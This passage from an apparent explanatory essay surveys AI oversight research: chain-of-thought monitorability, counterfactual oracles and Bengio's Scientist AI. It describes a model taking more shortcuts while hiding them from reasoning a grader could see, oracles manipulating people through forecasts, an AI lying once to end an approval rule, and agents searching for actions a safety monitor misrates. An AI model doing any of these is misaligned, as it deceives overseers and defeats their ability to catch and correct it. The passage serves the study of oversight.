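Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the October 2026 safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.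 This comparison is fairly good evidence that the model mentioned shortcuts less because the grader could see its reasoning, although the run was small and didn't produce any model that Google released.

Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that the model took a shortcut, and then find that its reasoning doesn't mention one. This should have lowered their estimate to about 1% at the start of that training, but only to about 4% by the end, even though the reasoning looked cleaner by then.

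Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody penalises it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Better base-model training and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. These measures are imperfect, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers may not notice this right away. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

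The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release model tests to track the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving AI. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Confessions might remain useful for longer, because OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had written no reasoning.

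### Counterfactual oracles

An AI has no reason to lie if it gains nothing from being believed. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a way to arrange this for oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Most oracles would still have a reason to manipulate people, because their answers change what people do. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts could predict that a bank will fail and be right because the prediction started a panic.

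A counterfactual oracle gets its reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a machine hides one answer in every 100, chosen at random, and later scores it against what happened. People read the other 99 answers, but the oracle gets no score for them. It doesn't know which answers the machine will hide, so its best strategy is always to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The oracle can't raise its score by starting a panic, because people only see the forecasts that aren't scored.

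The main objection is that this method works only for questions that someone can score without using the answer. Overseers can't use it to ask whether dropping the approval rule would be safe, because they would have to drop the rule to score the reply. The forecast also describes what happens if nobody reads it, which may differ from what happens if overseers act on it.

Overseers can get around part of this by asking about a human judgment instead. They could ask the oracle whether an independent board would find the rule unnecessary after studying it for a month. If the machine erases the answer, the board does the study and the answer is scored against its verdict. Otherwise the overseers read the answer and skip the study. The answer predicts the board's opinion, including any mistakes the board would make, but the oracle can't raise its score by misleading the overseers about that opinion.

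This assumes that the oracle cares only about its score on the current question. If training has produced an AI that cares more about ending the approval rule, it could give a false answer and accept a 1% chance of a bad score. Random erasure helps detect an AI that lies often, since the erased answers are a fair sample of all its answers. But if an AI lies only once, the overseers have a 99% chance of reading that lie and a 1% chance of scoring it.

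### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals and to explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by estimating probabilities, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. If several theories fit equally well, the answer should reflect all of them instead of confidently choosing one.

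An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies. A Scientist AI would instead treat a written statement as an event to be explained. Given the 200-step argument, it would consider that the approval rule might be unnecessary, but also that an AI constrained by the rule might have written the same argument even if the rule were necessary. It would in effect estimate *t* and *f* for the overseers.

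Critics can object that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and ask again. The combined system would then have a goal even though the predictor has none. People also want AIs that do things, so a developer who built only predictors might lose out to competitors.

Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor to restrain agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the system would block it if the estimate was too high. The system could check every action the AI in the example proposes, including those a tired human reviewer might approve without reading.

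They also answer the worry that the predictor might develop aims of its own. Its training would reward only accurate probabilities, and each question has one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on people. A real system would only approximate those probabilities, so an agent that wanted to get around it could search for harmful actions that the system mistakenly rated as safe.
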